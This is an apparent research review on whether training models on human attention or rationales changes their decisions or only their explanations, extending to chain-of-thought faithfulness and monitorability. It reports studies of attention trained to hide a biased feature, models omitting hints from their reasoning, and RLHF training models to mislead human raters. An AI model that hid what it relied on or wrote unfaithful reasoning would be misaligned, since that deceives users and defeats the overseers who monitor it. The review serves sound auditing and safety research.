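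Experiments that hide part of an image give some idea of whether a model does better when limited to what experts use. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc. A network given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for one given the whole photograph. Here, the restriction seems to have removed distractions.

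Chest X-rays gave the opposite result. Sourget and colleagues found that, for all five conditions tested, networks trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. This may be partly because of shortcuts, but also because of real evidence near the lungs, such as fluid around them or an enlarged heart. Widening the visible area around the lungs restored most of the performance. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) also found that tight masks made diagnosis worse and looser ones did less harm. A gaze map that covers only the most obvious evidence could do similar harm.

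Sutariya and Petersen tested whether such limits also remove race. They trained disease models on one hospital's X-rays and tested them on another's. The last column is the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

| X-rays | Diagnosis, AUC | Race, AUC | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.742 | 0.623 | 0.078 |
| Only the lungs and a margin | 0.696 | 0.566 | 0.079 |
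| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.738 | 0.593 | 0.068 |

Keeping only the lungs in the image made race harder to recover, but it also made diagnosis worse and left the gap between groups unchanged. Cropping to a box gave better diagnosis and a smaller gap, though the change in the gap is small enough that it may be chance. Gaze training would be gentler than blacking out pixels, but it would face the same difficulty, because the lungs contain information about both disease and race.

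People's gaze also changes as they learn. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, Hegdé (2020) taught people with no medical training to detect certain signs of cancer in mammograms by telling them whether each answer was right. Their eye movements changed as they improved. A model trained on their earlier gaze would have learned to look in places they later found less useful.

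## Does the training change the decision or only the explanation?

Training on radiologists' gaze removes an unwanted signal only if the model learns to attend to the lungs and also stops using everything else. It may not stop, because a model can have human-like attention weights while its output depends entirely on something no person would mark.

### A two-word example

Suppose a classifier reads two-word film reviews and decides whether they are positive. The first word is "superb" or "dreadful", and people highlight it as the reason for the label. The second word is "drama" or "horror". In the training data, every drama gets a positive review and every horror film a negative one, so the classifier can use the genre as a shortcut.

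Let a be the value of the first word (+1 for "superb", −1 for "dreadful") and b the value of the second (+1 for "drama", −1 for "horror"). The classifier works in three steps:

1. The first layer fills both positions with the second word: h₁ = b and h₂ = b.
2. The last layer puts all its attention on the first position: s = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂ = b.
3. The output is p(positive) = 1/(1 + e^(−3s)).

The human map is (1, 0) and the last layer's attention weights are also (1, 0), so the KL divergence between them is 1 × ln(1/1) = 0. The task loss on the training reviews is about 0.05, the same as it would be if the classifier used a instead of b. Neither loss would be lower if the classifier used the highlighted word, so minimizing them does not push the classifier to use it.

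Changing the input shows the difference. A blank has a value of 0.

| Input | p(positive) |
|---|---|
| superb drama | 0.95 |
| superb (blank) | 0.50 |
| (blank) drama | 0.95 |
| dreadful drama | 0.95 |
| superb horror | 0.05 |

Only the attention map that the training rewarded is misleading. Deleting "drama" lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.45, while deleting "superb" has no effect. Gradients would also reveal the shortcut, because the slope with respect to a is zero. So would multiplying the two layers' attention weights, which traces all of the output back to "drama".

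### Highlights that changed one map

Something similar happens in real text classifiers. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a small language model on short film reviews with highlighted words. Joshi and colleagues had used much the same set-up when they reported better accuracy on new kinds of review. Ferreira and colleagues trained each version of the model 15 times from different random starting points, then used several methods to measure which words it relied on, including some methods that no version had been trained on.

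The table shows how well each measure picks out the highlighted words, scored by AUC, where 50 is chance. Rollout traces attention through all the layers, and the gradient method multiplies each word's gradient by the numbers that encode the word. ALTI and DecompX, which the researchers used only for checking, trace each word's contribution through the whole network in more detail. In the "strict" versions, the mismatch with the highlights had to be close to the lowest that any training could reach.

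| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Top-layer attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Gradient, strict | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

Training the top layer's attention raised its score from 35.6 to 78.6. Three of the other four measures hardly moved, and the fourth, ALTI, rose by 5.5 points. Ferreira and colleagues checked each layer and found that attention had become more human-like only at the top. They conclude that the model could still use other words in the lower layers, where the loss did not apply, without the top layer's attention showing it.

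The strict rollout version is different, because every measure rose. To match the highlights on a map that covers all the layers, the model apparently had to change what it relied on. That cost accuracy, as these F1 scores show:

| Training | Short film reviews (familiar) | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Top-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
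| Rollout, strict | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Gradient, strict | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The version that did best on new kinds of review had barely changed its reliance on the highlighted words, and the versions that relied on them more did worse. Across training runs, plausibility did not predict accuracy on new reviews. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the connection between this training and reliance on plausible words "has been overstated". The gains seem to come partly from avoiding the occasional run that generalises badly, and a loss that uses no human highlights might provide the same benefit.

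The strict versions are an extreme case, so they do not show that all extra reliance on highlighted words is harmful. A review can contain useful evidence outside the highlights, and a near-perfect match may force a model to ignore it. The researchers tried many values of λ, the weight on the mismatch, and classification got worse as the match improved, but they tested only one language model on one task. The strict rollout version also lost more on the familiar reviews (3.3 points) than on any of the new kinds, so relying on the highlights seems to have harmed its classification generally rather than specifically its ability to handle unfamiliar text.

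### Attention that hides a feature

A developer could also exploit this weakness. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to put little attention on certain words needed for the task. In one task, the classifier decided from a short biography whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so words like "she" and "Mr" helped predict the answer. In another task, the classifier judged a film review that came with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the training discouraged attention to the review.

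Each "before and after" cell compares ordinary training with training that discouraged attention to the needed words. The BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, before and after | Attention on the words, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% / 96.4% | 50.3% / 0.08% |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% / 97.2% | 13.9% / 0.01% |
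| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% / 99.9% | 80.8% / under 0.001% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% / 90.9% | 59.0% / under 0.01% |
| Film reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% / 60.6% | 77.7% / 0.04% |

In the first four rows, the attention almost vanished and the accuracy stayed the same. The classifiers must still have used the words, because they could not reach that accuracy without them. The BiLSTM on film reviews is an exception. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it was too small to reduce its attention to the words and stay accurate at the same time.

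Researchers trained a BiLSTM to identify gender, then set its attention to the gender words to zero. It still got over 99% of cases right because its earlier layer had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A simpler model that could not pass information between words instead made the vectors for the gender words longer, which offset their small attention weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original.

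Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students the occupation predictions with the most-attended words highlighted. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights showed ordinary attention, and none when they showed the altered attention. They gave the ordinary highlights 3.00 out of 4 for how well they captured the reasons for the predictions, and the altered highlights 2.67. Three people is a tiny sample, though they agreed almost perfectly.

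An annotator would not highlight "Ms" as evidence that someone is a physician, so a loss that rewards attention to the highlighted words also discourages attention to "Ms". Training on human attention could therefore hide a bias that ordinary attention weights would have revealed, even if nobody intends to deceive.

### Do human-like maps go with right answers?

Ying and colleagues, who developed VisFIS, examined how plausibility relates to accuracy in 4 million predictions on CLEVR-XAI, the computer-generated scenes whose "human" maps come from software. They scored the plausibility of each prediction's map by its rank correlation with the reference map. They scored its faithfulness with the two deletion tests, keeping only the top 10%, 25% and 50% of regions (sufficiency) or removing them (comprehensiveness).

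When the map was faithful, the chance of a right answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible maps to about 90% for the most plausible. When the map was unfaithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This makes sense because an unfaithful map that resembles the human one is not evidence that the model used the right regions.

The pattern does not prove that using the right regions caused the right answers, since an easy question about one large object might produce both a correct answer and a plausible, faithful map. But the pattern does explain why plausibility alone is a poor predictor of a whole model's accuracy. Across models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 ± 0.19.

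The most accurate version of the model had less human-like maps than the ordinary model's. The table compares VisFIS with some of its parts. The last three columns give results from behavioural tests that hide regions, and a lower figure is better only in the last column.

| Training | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Plausibility | Accuracy with only important regions | Same answer when unimportant regions change | Confidence with only unimportant regions |
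|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8 | 28.8 | 48.8 | 77.9 | 55.2 |
| Map matching only | 41.6 | 37.2 | 61.2 | 79.5 | 64.2 |
| Uncertainty loss only | 38.3 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 86.6 | 4.2 |
| Random hiding, no maps | 39.1 | 17.3 | 73.6 | 92.6 | 60.9 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 22.7 | 76.7 | 91.7 | 43.6 |

Choosing the model with the most plausible maps would mean choosing the one trained only to match human maps, and losing 2.2 points of accuracy. VisFIS includes the same map-matching term, but its other terms seem to make its maps less like the human ones. The uncertainty loss reduced plausibility to 8.6 when used alone.

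The behavioural tests look like a better guide, since they measure what the model does. Ying and colleagues therefore checked whether these scores could predict, from results on familiar questions alone, how well a model would do on out-of-distribution ones. They fitted a formula to 90 models, tested it on 10 others, and repeated this 10,000 times.

| Information about the model | Correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy |
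|---|---|
| Accuracy with only important regions | 0.333 |
| Same answer when unimportant regions change | 0.157 |
| Confidence with only unimportant regions | 0.021 |
| Ordinary accuracy on familiar questions | 0.863 |
| Ordinary accuracy and all three behavioural scores | 0.852 |
| Ordinary accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 |

Ordinary accuracy alone was a good predictor, and adding the "right reasons" scores did not improve the predictions. They became very slightly worse, probably because a more complicated formula was being fitted to only 90 models. Ying and colleagues still think the behaviours are desirable, but they do not recommend using the scores to measure how well a model will generalise.

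That conclusion may depend on how the test data differ from the training data. In these tests, the out-of-distribution questions differed mainly in which answers were common. A score for ignoring unimportant regions might be more useful if those regions changed, as when a polar bear appears on grass.

### When behaviour changes too

The VisFIS results also include some of the better evidence that this training can change decisions. VisFIS improved all three behavioural scores, but it trained models on tasks closely related to those tests and hid regions in the same way. Random hiding without maps produced most of the improvement in the first score and all of it in the second, so models may mostly have adapted to incomplete photos. The third score improved only with real maps, and random hiding made it worse.

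The version trained only to make its gradient maps match the target maps is more informative, because its training never hid any regions. Even so, its accuracy when shown only the important regions rose from 48.8% to 61.2%, so the model had learned to get more from those regions. However, it also became more confident when shown only the unimportant regions, which is the opposite of what the training should achieve.

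Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, report a similar change for text. One part of their system picks out the most important words, and another predicts the label. They trained both parts together, rewarding the word-picker for matching human highlights and for choosing words that passed the two deletion tests. On the dataset of sentence pairs, they compared this with a version trained without those extra losses:

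| Measure | Without extra losses | With extra losses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Overlap with human highlights (F1) | 0.254 | 0.792 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.243 | 0.329 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.059 |

After training, the predictions depended more on the chosen words, which also became much more human-like. Both deletion scores also improved on sentence pairs from other sources, including HANS, a dataset designed to detect models' reliance on surface features such as shared words. But accuracy on HANS fell from 67.1% to 66.1%, when it should have risen if the model had replaced its shortcuts with the reasons people use.

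The model was trained to improve its deletion scores, so they are weak evidence of a general change. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the human highlights from that of the deletion losses, which could have made the word choices more faithful without human data. The explanations were less reliable when the model was wrong. The chosen words still matched human highlights fairly well (0.70, compared with 0.80 for correct predictions), but the sufficiency score was worse (0.157, compared with 0.049). A person checking a wrong answer would therefore see a reasonable-looking explanation that accounted for less of the model's confidence.

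These cases, together with Ferreira and colleagues' strict rollout model, show that human-attention supervision can change what a model relies on. It seems more likely to do so when the loss covers the whole path from input to output. But a change in reliance does not always improve accuracy, which rose in one of these cases, stayed about the same in another and fell in the third.

### Is attention an explanation at all?

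Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain anything, even in models trained without human data. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that the weights mostly do not. They compared attention weights with gradients in models for classifying texts, answering questions and judging sentence pairs. The table gives the average rank correlations for three of the datasets, with a range where the two classes differed. The BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer, while the other model processes each word separately.

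| Dataset | BiLSTM | No mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.34–0.36 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.07–0.21 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.40–0.42 | 0.75 |

The contrast supports the mechanism in the two-word example, since attention agreed well with gradients only when no earlier layer had mixed the words.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights in trained models. In one negative film review, the model had attended to the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on words such as "was", that produced the same prediction of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction for that review by only 0.006. They argued that if the model would have given the same output with its attention elsewhere, the original weights do not explain why it gave that output.

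Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the second argument because the model would never have produced the replacement weights. It computes its attention with parameters learned along with the rest of the model. They also pointed out that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. For a film review of 179 words, the model assigns 179 weights but outputs a single number, so many combinations of weights will give the same result.

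"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention. On one dataset of news articles, a model that gave every word equal weight scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention, so Jain and Wallace had little reason to expect that changing the weights would change the predictions there. Learned attention did matter on the diabetes records, where it scored 0.775, compared with 0.706 for equal weights.

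Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained new models to make nearly the same predictions as the originals with attention as different as possible. This avoids the objection that no model would produce such weights. They largely succeeded. On long film reviews, a model with very different attention scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. But changing the weights was harder than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested, because one set of parameters now had to work for every review.

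To test whether the original weights were any better than the altered ones, they gave both to a simple classifier that looks at each word without its context. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores.

| Word weights | Diabetes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
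| From the model with altered attention | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, so they were not arbitrary. On a fourth dataset, of patients with anaemia, the altered weights worked just as well, perhaps because a few words reveal the answer and are hard to avoid. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may be good enough for someone who wants a plausible explanation, but that, given their results, anyone who wants the one faithful explanation of a decision should be cautious.

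This experiment shows that ordinary attention tends to find words that are useful for the task, but not that the original model's decision depended on those words, since a BiLSTM can also use information from neighbouring words. Human-attention supervision weakens even the first conclusion, since the model may attend to certain words because the loss directly rewards it, rather than because doing so helps with the task. As Pruthi and colleagues point out, any insight from attention weights depends on knowing what the training rewarded.

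Later work mostly treats attention as a clue to be checked. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to show which sentences of a legal case matter to a prediction, then removes the most-attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that was told not to use a particular word. The model's average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal, meaning it shows where information can flow but not whether the model uses it. Averaging over many attention heads could also hide a difference in a few of them.

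### Auditing with a different method

If a model is trained to produce attention maps that resemble human ones, the resemblance shows only that the training worked. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, trains a classifier's attention on human rationales and then presents the most-attended words as the classifier's own rationale. Overlap between those words and human highlights does not show whether the classifier relies on them, although deletion tests on the same words could.

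The obvious remedy is to audit the model with a method that was not used in its training. In Ferreira and colleagues' results, strict training on the gradient map raised that map's score by 30.8 points but the DecompX score by only 2.8, so an auditor who used gradients would have greatly overestimated the change. A method that covers only one layer is also a poor choice, because the relevant computation may happen in other layers.

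A second attribution map may still not show whether training changed the decision or only the explanation. In the harmonized vision transformer, gradients showed an improvement that attention rollout did not. The network may have changed less than the gradients suggested, or rollout may have missed a real change.

Changing the input gives a more direct answer. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) prove that if two inputs differ in only one feature and the model gives them different decisions, that feature influences the model, even if its explanations leave it out. An auditor could change "Ms" to "Mr" in a biography, along with the pronouns, and see whether the predicted occupation changes. In the two-word example, changing "drama" to "horror" reverses the decision, while changing "superb" to "dreadful" does not change it.

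The test is better at exposing a hidden feature than at ruling one out. Schneider and colleagues note that nobody can check every possible input, and that the available data may not contain two inputs that differ in only one way. Changing "Ms" will also have no effect if the name of a women's college later in the biography is enough to produce the same decision.

An auditor who deletes parts of the input should fill the gaps with something other than the filler used in training, in case the model has learned to respond to that filler. The auditor should also run the same tests on a model trained only on labels and on one trained with shuffled human attention maps.

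The audit also has to stay separate from development. If developers train many models and keep the one with the best audit score, they may end up with a model that does well on the audit without relying on the right evidence. They would then need another method to check which evidence the model relies on.

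## Does rewarding convincing reasoning make it less faithful?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can differ from what the answer depended on, just as a trained attention map can, though readers may take it as a record of how the model reached the answer. Rewarding models for convincing people favors reasoning that leaves out causes people would find unconvincing. It is less clear whether this makes the reasoning less faithful overall, and some recent changes that make reasoning less revealing have other causes.

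### How models learn to write reasoning

Models first learn to write reasoning by imitation. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each word of an existing text:

imitation loss = −Σₜ ln p(wordₜ | question and earlier words)

When a model is trained to imitate text, the loss is lowest when it writes what the original author wrote, however the model computes its own answer. If people wrote the text, this training directly rewards plausibility.

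In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer:

rating loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred))) )

Here r is the reward model's score for a response. The language model is then trained to increase this score. If the raters saw the reasoning, this training rewards reasoning that people find convincing.

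Developers can also score each step of the reasoning, which rewards steps that are right or that look right to the judge. Or they can reward only the final answer, which a program can often check without anyone reading the reasoning. A common version of this changes the model's parameters in proportion to:

(reward − average reward) × Σₜ ∂/∂θ ln p(wordₜ)

A training method that scores only the final answer rewards neither plausibility nor faithfulness. Suppose a model tries a problem ten times, gets five right, and earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Every word in the five successful chains of reasoning gets a weight of +0.5, and every word in the others gets −0.5. In a successful chain, a sentence that contributed nothing gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

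Most models go through several of these stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model rewarded mainly for its final answers, with an added reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. The added reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### Training on written explanations

A free-text rationale explains a label in writing rather than by highlighting words. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether learning to write these explanations makes models rely less on shortcuts. They trained six language models of 140 to 774 million parameters to judge sentence pairs and answer common-sense questions. The models wrote the label before the explanation because earlier work had found that this order gave better results. The explanation therefore could not affect the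 label, so any benefit must come from how the training changed the model.

The sentence pairs contain many shortcuts. For example, pairs with the word "nobody" are often contradictions. The table shows accuracy for one model, BART-large, after training on 1,000 pairs. In the shuffled control, each pair came with the explanation for a different pair.

| Test | No explanations | Change with real ones | Change with shuffled ones |
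|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 84.62% | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Pairs that people edited to change the label | 71.20% | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| Pairs where shortcuts suggest the wrong label | 73.82% | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| HANS | 50.18% | +0.44 | +0.86 |

The content of the explanations mattered, since mismatched ones mostly did harm, but the gain over no explanations was only one or two points. HANS, which tests for reliance on surface features, seems to be an exception, but a score near 50% there is about what guessing would give.

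But when Ross and colleagues trained on more data, up to 100,000 sentence pairs, explanations made most of the models do worse on at least some of the tests for shortcuts. BART-large was largely an exception, and the larger model in each family generally benefited more from explanations. The smaller models may have lacked the capacity to learn both to explain and to judge well, but the experiments don't test this.

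The kind of explanation also mattered. On the common-sense questions, BART-large scored 48.3% without explanations. Explaining why the right answer was right raised the score by 2.2 points, explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1, and doing both lowered it by 2.3. One question asked where to get a dog, and the explanations of the wrong answers pointed out that dogs found outside are strays and that a neighbour's dog belongs to the neighbour. A person would find this sensible, so an explanation can be plausible and still be poor training material. Cutting the harmful explanations to the length of the helpful ones didn't remove the harm, so their length was not the problem.

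Explanations that come before the answer could have a larger effect, because the model can use them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to explain before answering on 18 tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote the training explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Accuracy was more than 40 points higher than with training on answers alone on each of the four sets of maths problems, but it was lower on 11 of the 18 tasks.

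To find out why, Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations with meaningless filler of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the harm came from the explanations' content, not their format. They also read 100 cases in which the model trained on explanations was wrong and the other model was right. The reasoning was illogical or irrelevant in 75 cases and just restated the question in 23. The answer contradicted the reasoning in only 2. This is consistent with bad reasoning leading the model to wrong answers, but the model might also have written reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

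The explanations improved what the researchers call reliability on 12 of the tasks. They mean calibration, which is whether a model that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time. They asked each question ten times and counted the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and computed:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

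On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average calibration error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with explanations. Across all the tasks, gains in calibration and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. Part of that correlation may be arithmetic, because an overconfident model becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises and its confidence doesn't. Calibration is also different from faithfulness, because a model could be exactly as accurate as its confidence implies and still write reasoning unrelated to its answers.

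### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding something to a question that should not change the answer. If the answer does change, they check whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, cues toward particular answers. In one test, the right answer to every worked example before the question was "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. When the cues pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers, and only 1 of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

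*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example in which only the order of the options changed. A model had to decide whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When option B was "implausible", it chose B again and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take them. Either explanation might convince someone who hadn't seen the other.

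Later models, trained to reason at length, mentioned such cues more often, but still less than half the time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

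Chen and colleagues also trained a model further, rewarding only its final answers. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. Rewarding reasoning for being useful rather than convincing therefore seems to make it somewhat more faithful, but not reliably so.

When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, the rest of its reasoning isn't necessarily false. The hint might lead the model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it, which would make the written reasoning incomplete rather than invented. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down, whereas it may need to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation, and these are more likely to affect the answer.

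Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with only the first quarter of its reasoning as with all of it, the rest probably did not determine the answer. The researchers found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

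This test can underrate how faithful a capable model's reasoning is. A model that can add two numbers without written working will still give the right sum if someone deletes the working, even if every line of it was true. The result shows that the model did not need the text to reach the answer, but it doesn't show whether the text described what happened inside the model.

### What human ratings reward

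Agarwal and colleagues argue that language model training favours plausibility. The models learn from human writing, so their explanations sound human by default. RLHF then rewards responses that seem coherent to the person rating them, which Agarwal and colleagues consider effectively the same as rewarding plausibility. Most tests of explanations also measure whether people like them, partly because researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness.

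This is an argument rather than an experiment. Plausibility and faithfulness do not always conflict, but they do when the true reason for an answer would convince people less than a false one. Suppose a model chooses an answer because the user suggested it, and raters give 3 out of 10 to reasoning that admits this and 8 to reasoning that presents a careful analysis. Training will favour the analysis, even if the model goes on choosing whatever the user suggests. If the model had really done the analysis, the same reward would favour a faithful account.

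Raters can also reward answers that are wrong but look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often than they did before the models were trained with RLHF, by 24.1 percentage points for the passage questions and 18.3 for the programs.

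That experiment measured whether people could recognise errors, not whether the models' explanations were faithful. But it supports the argument's main premise, that raters who cannot fully check the work will reward things other than correctness. The effect may be smaller when raters have more time or better tools.

### Plausibility and faithfulness can rise together

Some evidence points the other way. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) compared six versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. Three were base models, trained only to continue text, and three were chat models, also trained to follow instructions.

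Each model answered a question and then explained its answer. The researchers changed a few important words in the question so that a different answer became correct. They then restored the model's original internal values, one word position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each restoration brought back the original answer. They did the same for the explanation, which gave two maps of which internal values mattered:

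faithfulness score = cosine similarity between the answer's map and the explanation's map

The table multiplies these scores by 100, so 100 is the highest possible.

| Model | Common-sense questions | Illogical statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 13 | −6 |
| 2B chat | 25 | 44 |
| 9B base | 18 | 24 |
| 9B chat | 39 | 40 |
| 27B base | 34 | 39 |
| 27B chat | 37 | 51 |

On this measure of faithfulness, the chat models scored higher than the base models of the same size, and larger models mostly scored higher than smaller ones. Models that scored higher also tended to give explanations that GPT-4o rated as more plausible. The chat models' higher scores suggest that training models to please people doesn't always make their explanations less faithful.

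Yeo and colleagues urge caution because they compared so few models. Greater general ability could also raise both scores without either causing the other. In addition, the base models saw three worked examples, while the chat models saw none. Another measure of faithfulness compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. On this measure, the 27B chat model scored 15 on the common-sense questions, compared with 40 for its base version.

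The score is also a poor measure of whether an explanation is true. The answer and the explanation could depend on the same internal values even if the explanation misdescribes how the model used them. This may be why the results seem to contradict those of Lanham and colleagues, who found less faithful reasoning in larger models. Their study tested whether the answer depended on the written text, whereas the Gemma models wrote their explanations after answering, when the text could no longer affect the answer.

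### Scoring each step

Scoring the steps of an argument might avoid rewarding a persuasive overall impression, since a judge has to find the place where the argument fails. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used about 800,000 human labels on steps in maths solutions to train a network that estimates whether each step is correct. The score for a solution is the product of these probabilities:

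solution score = p(step 1 correct) × p(step 2 correct) × …

A solution with two good steps and one doubtful one might score 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.28. When this network chose the best of many solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer, compared with 72.4% for a network trained only on whether final answers were right.

Step scores can also improve the reasoning behind right answers. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) reduced the share of right-answer solutions with reasoning mistakes to 3.4%, from 14.0% with the previous best method. Rewarding only final answers could produce similar final-answer accuracy, but getting reasoning errors this low required human feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it.

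These gains don't show that the reasoning is faithful. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a model asked for 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, 120, but writing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 would be more useful to a student. A judge would mark the multiplication correct whether or not the model had used it to get the answer.

Step scoring has also proved hard to use at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge automatically whether one was right, and that models could learn to exploit the judge. DeepSeek relied mainly on checking final answers instead.

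### Penalising the reasoning

If training penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model can learn to stop writing the penalised content without changing what it does. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice".

OpenAI follows a similar policy but found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training. It concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

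Rewards can still affect reasoning that isn't graded. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that reasoning can become less revealing when the reward measures something other than what the developers intended. It lists another suspected cause, that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer. A model that learns to make its answers look good may therefore write its reasoning the same way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that reasoning written as part of an ordinary response faces the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the response.

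### When models need to write less

Recent tests focus on monitorability, which UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. Monitors often read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning does not have to be fully faithful to be useful to them, since it can omit a great deal and still reveal that something is wrong. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs.

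The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

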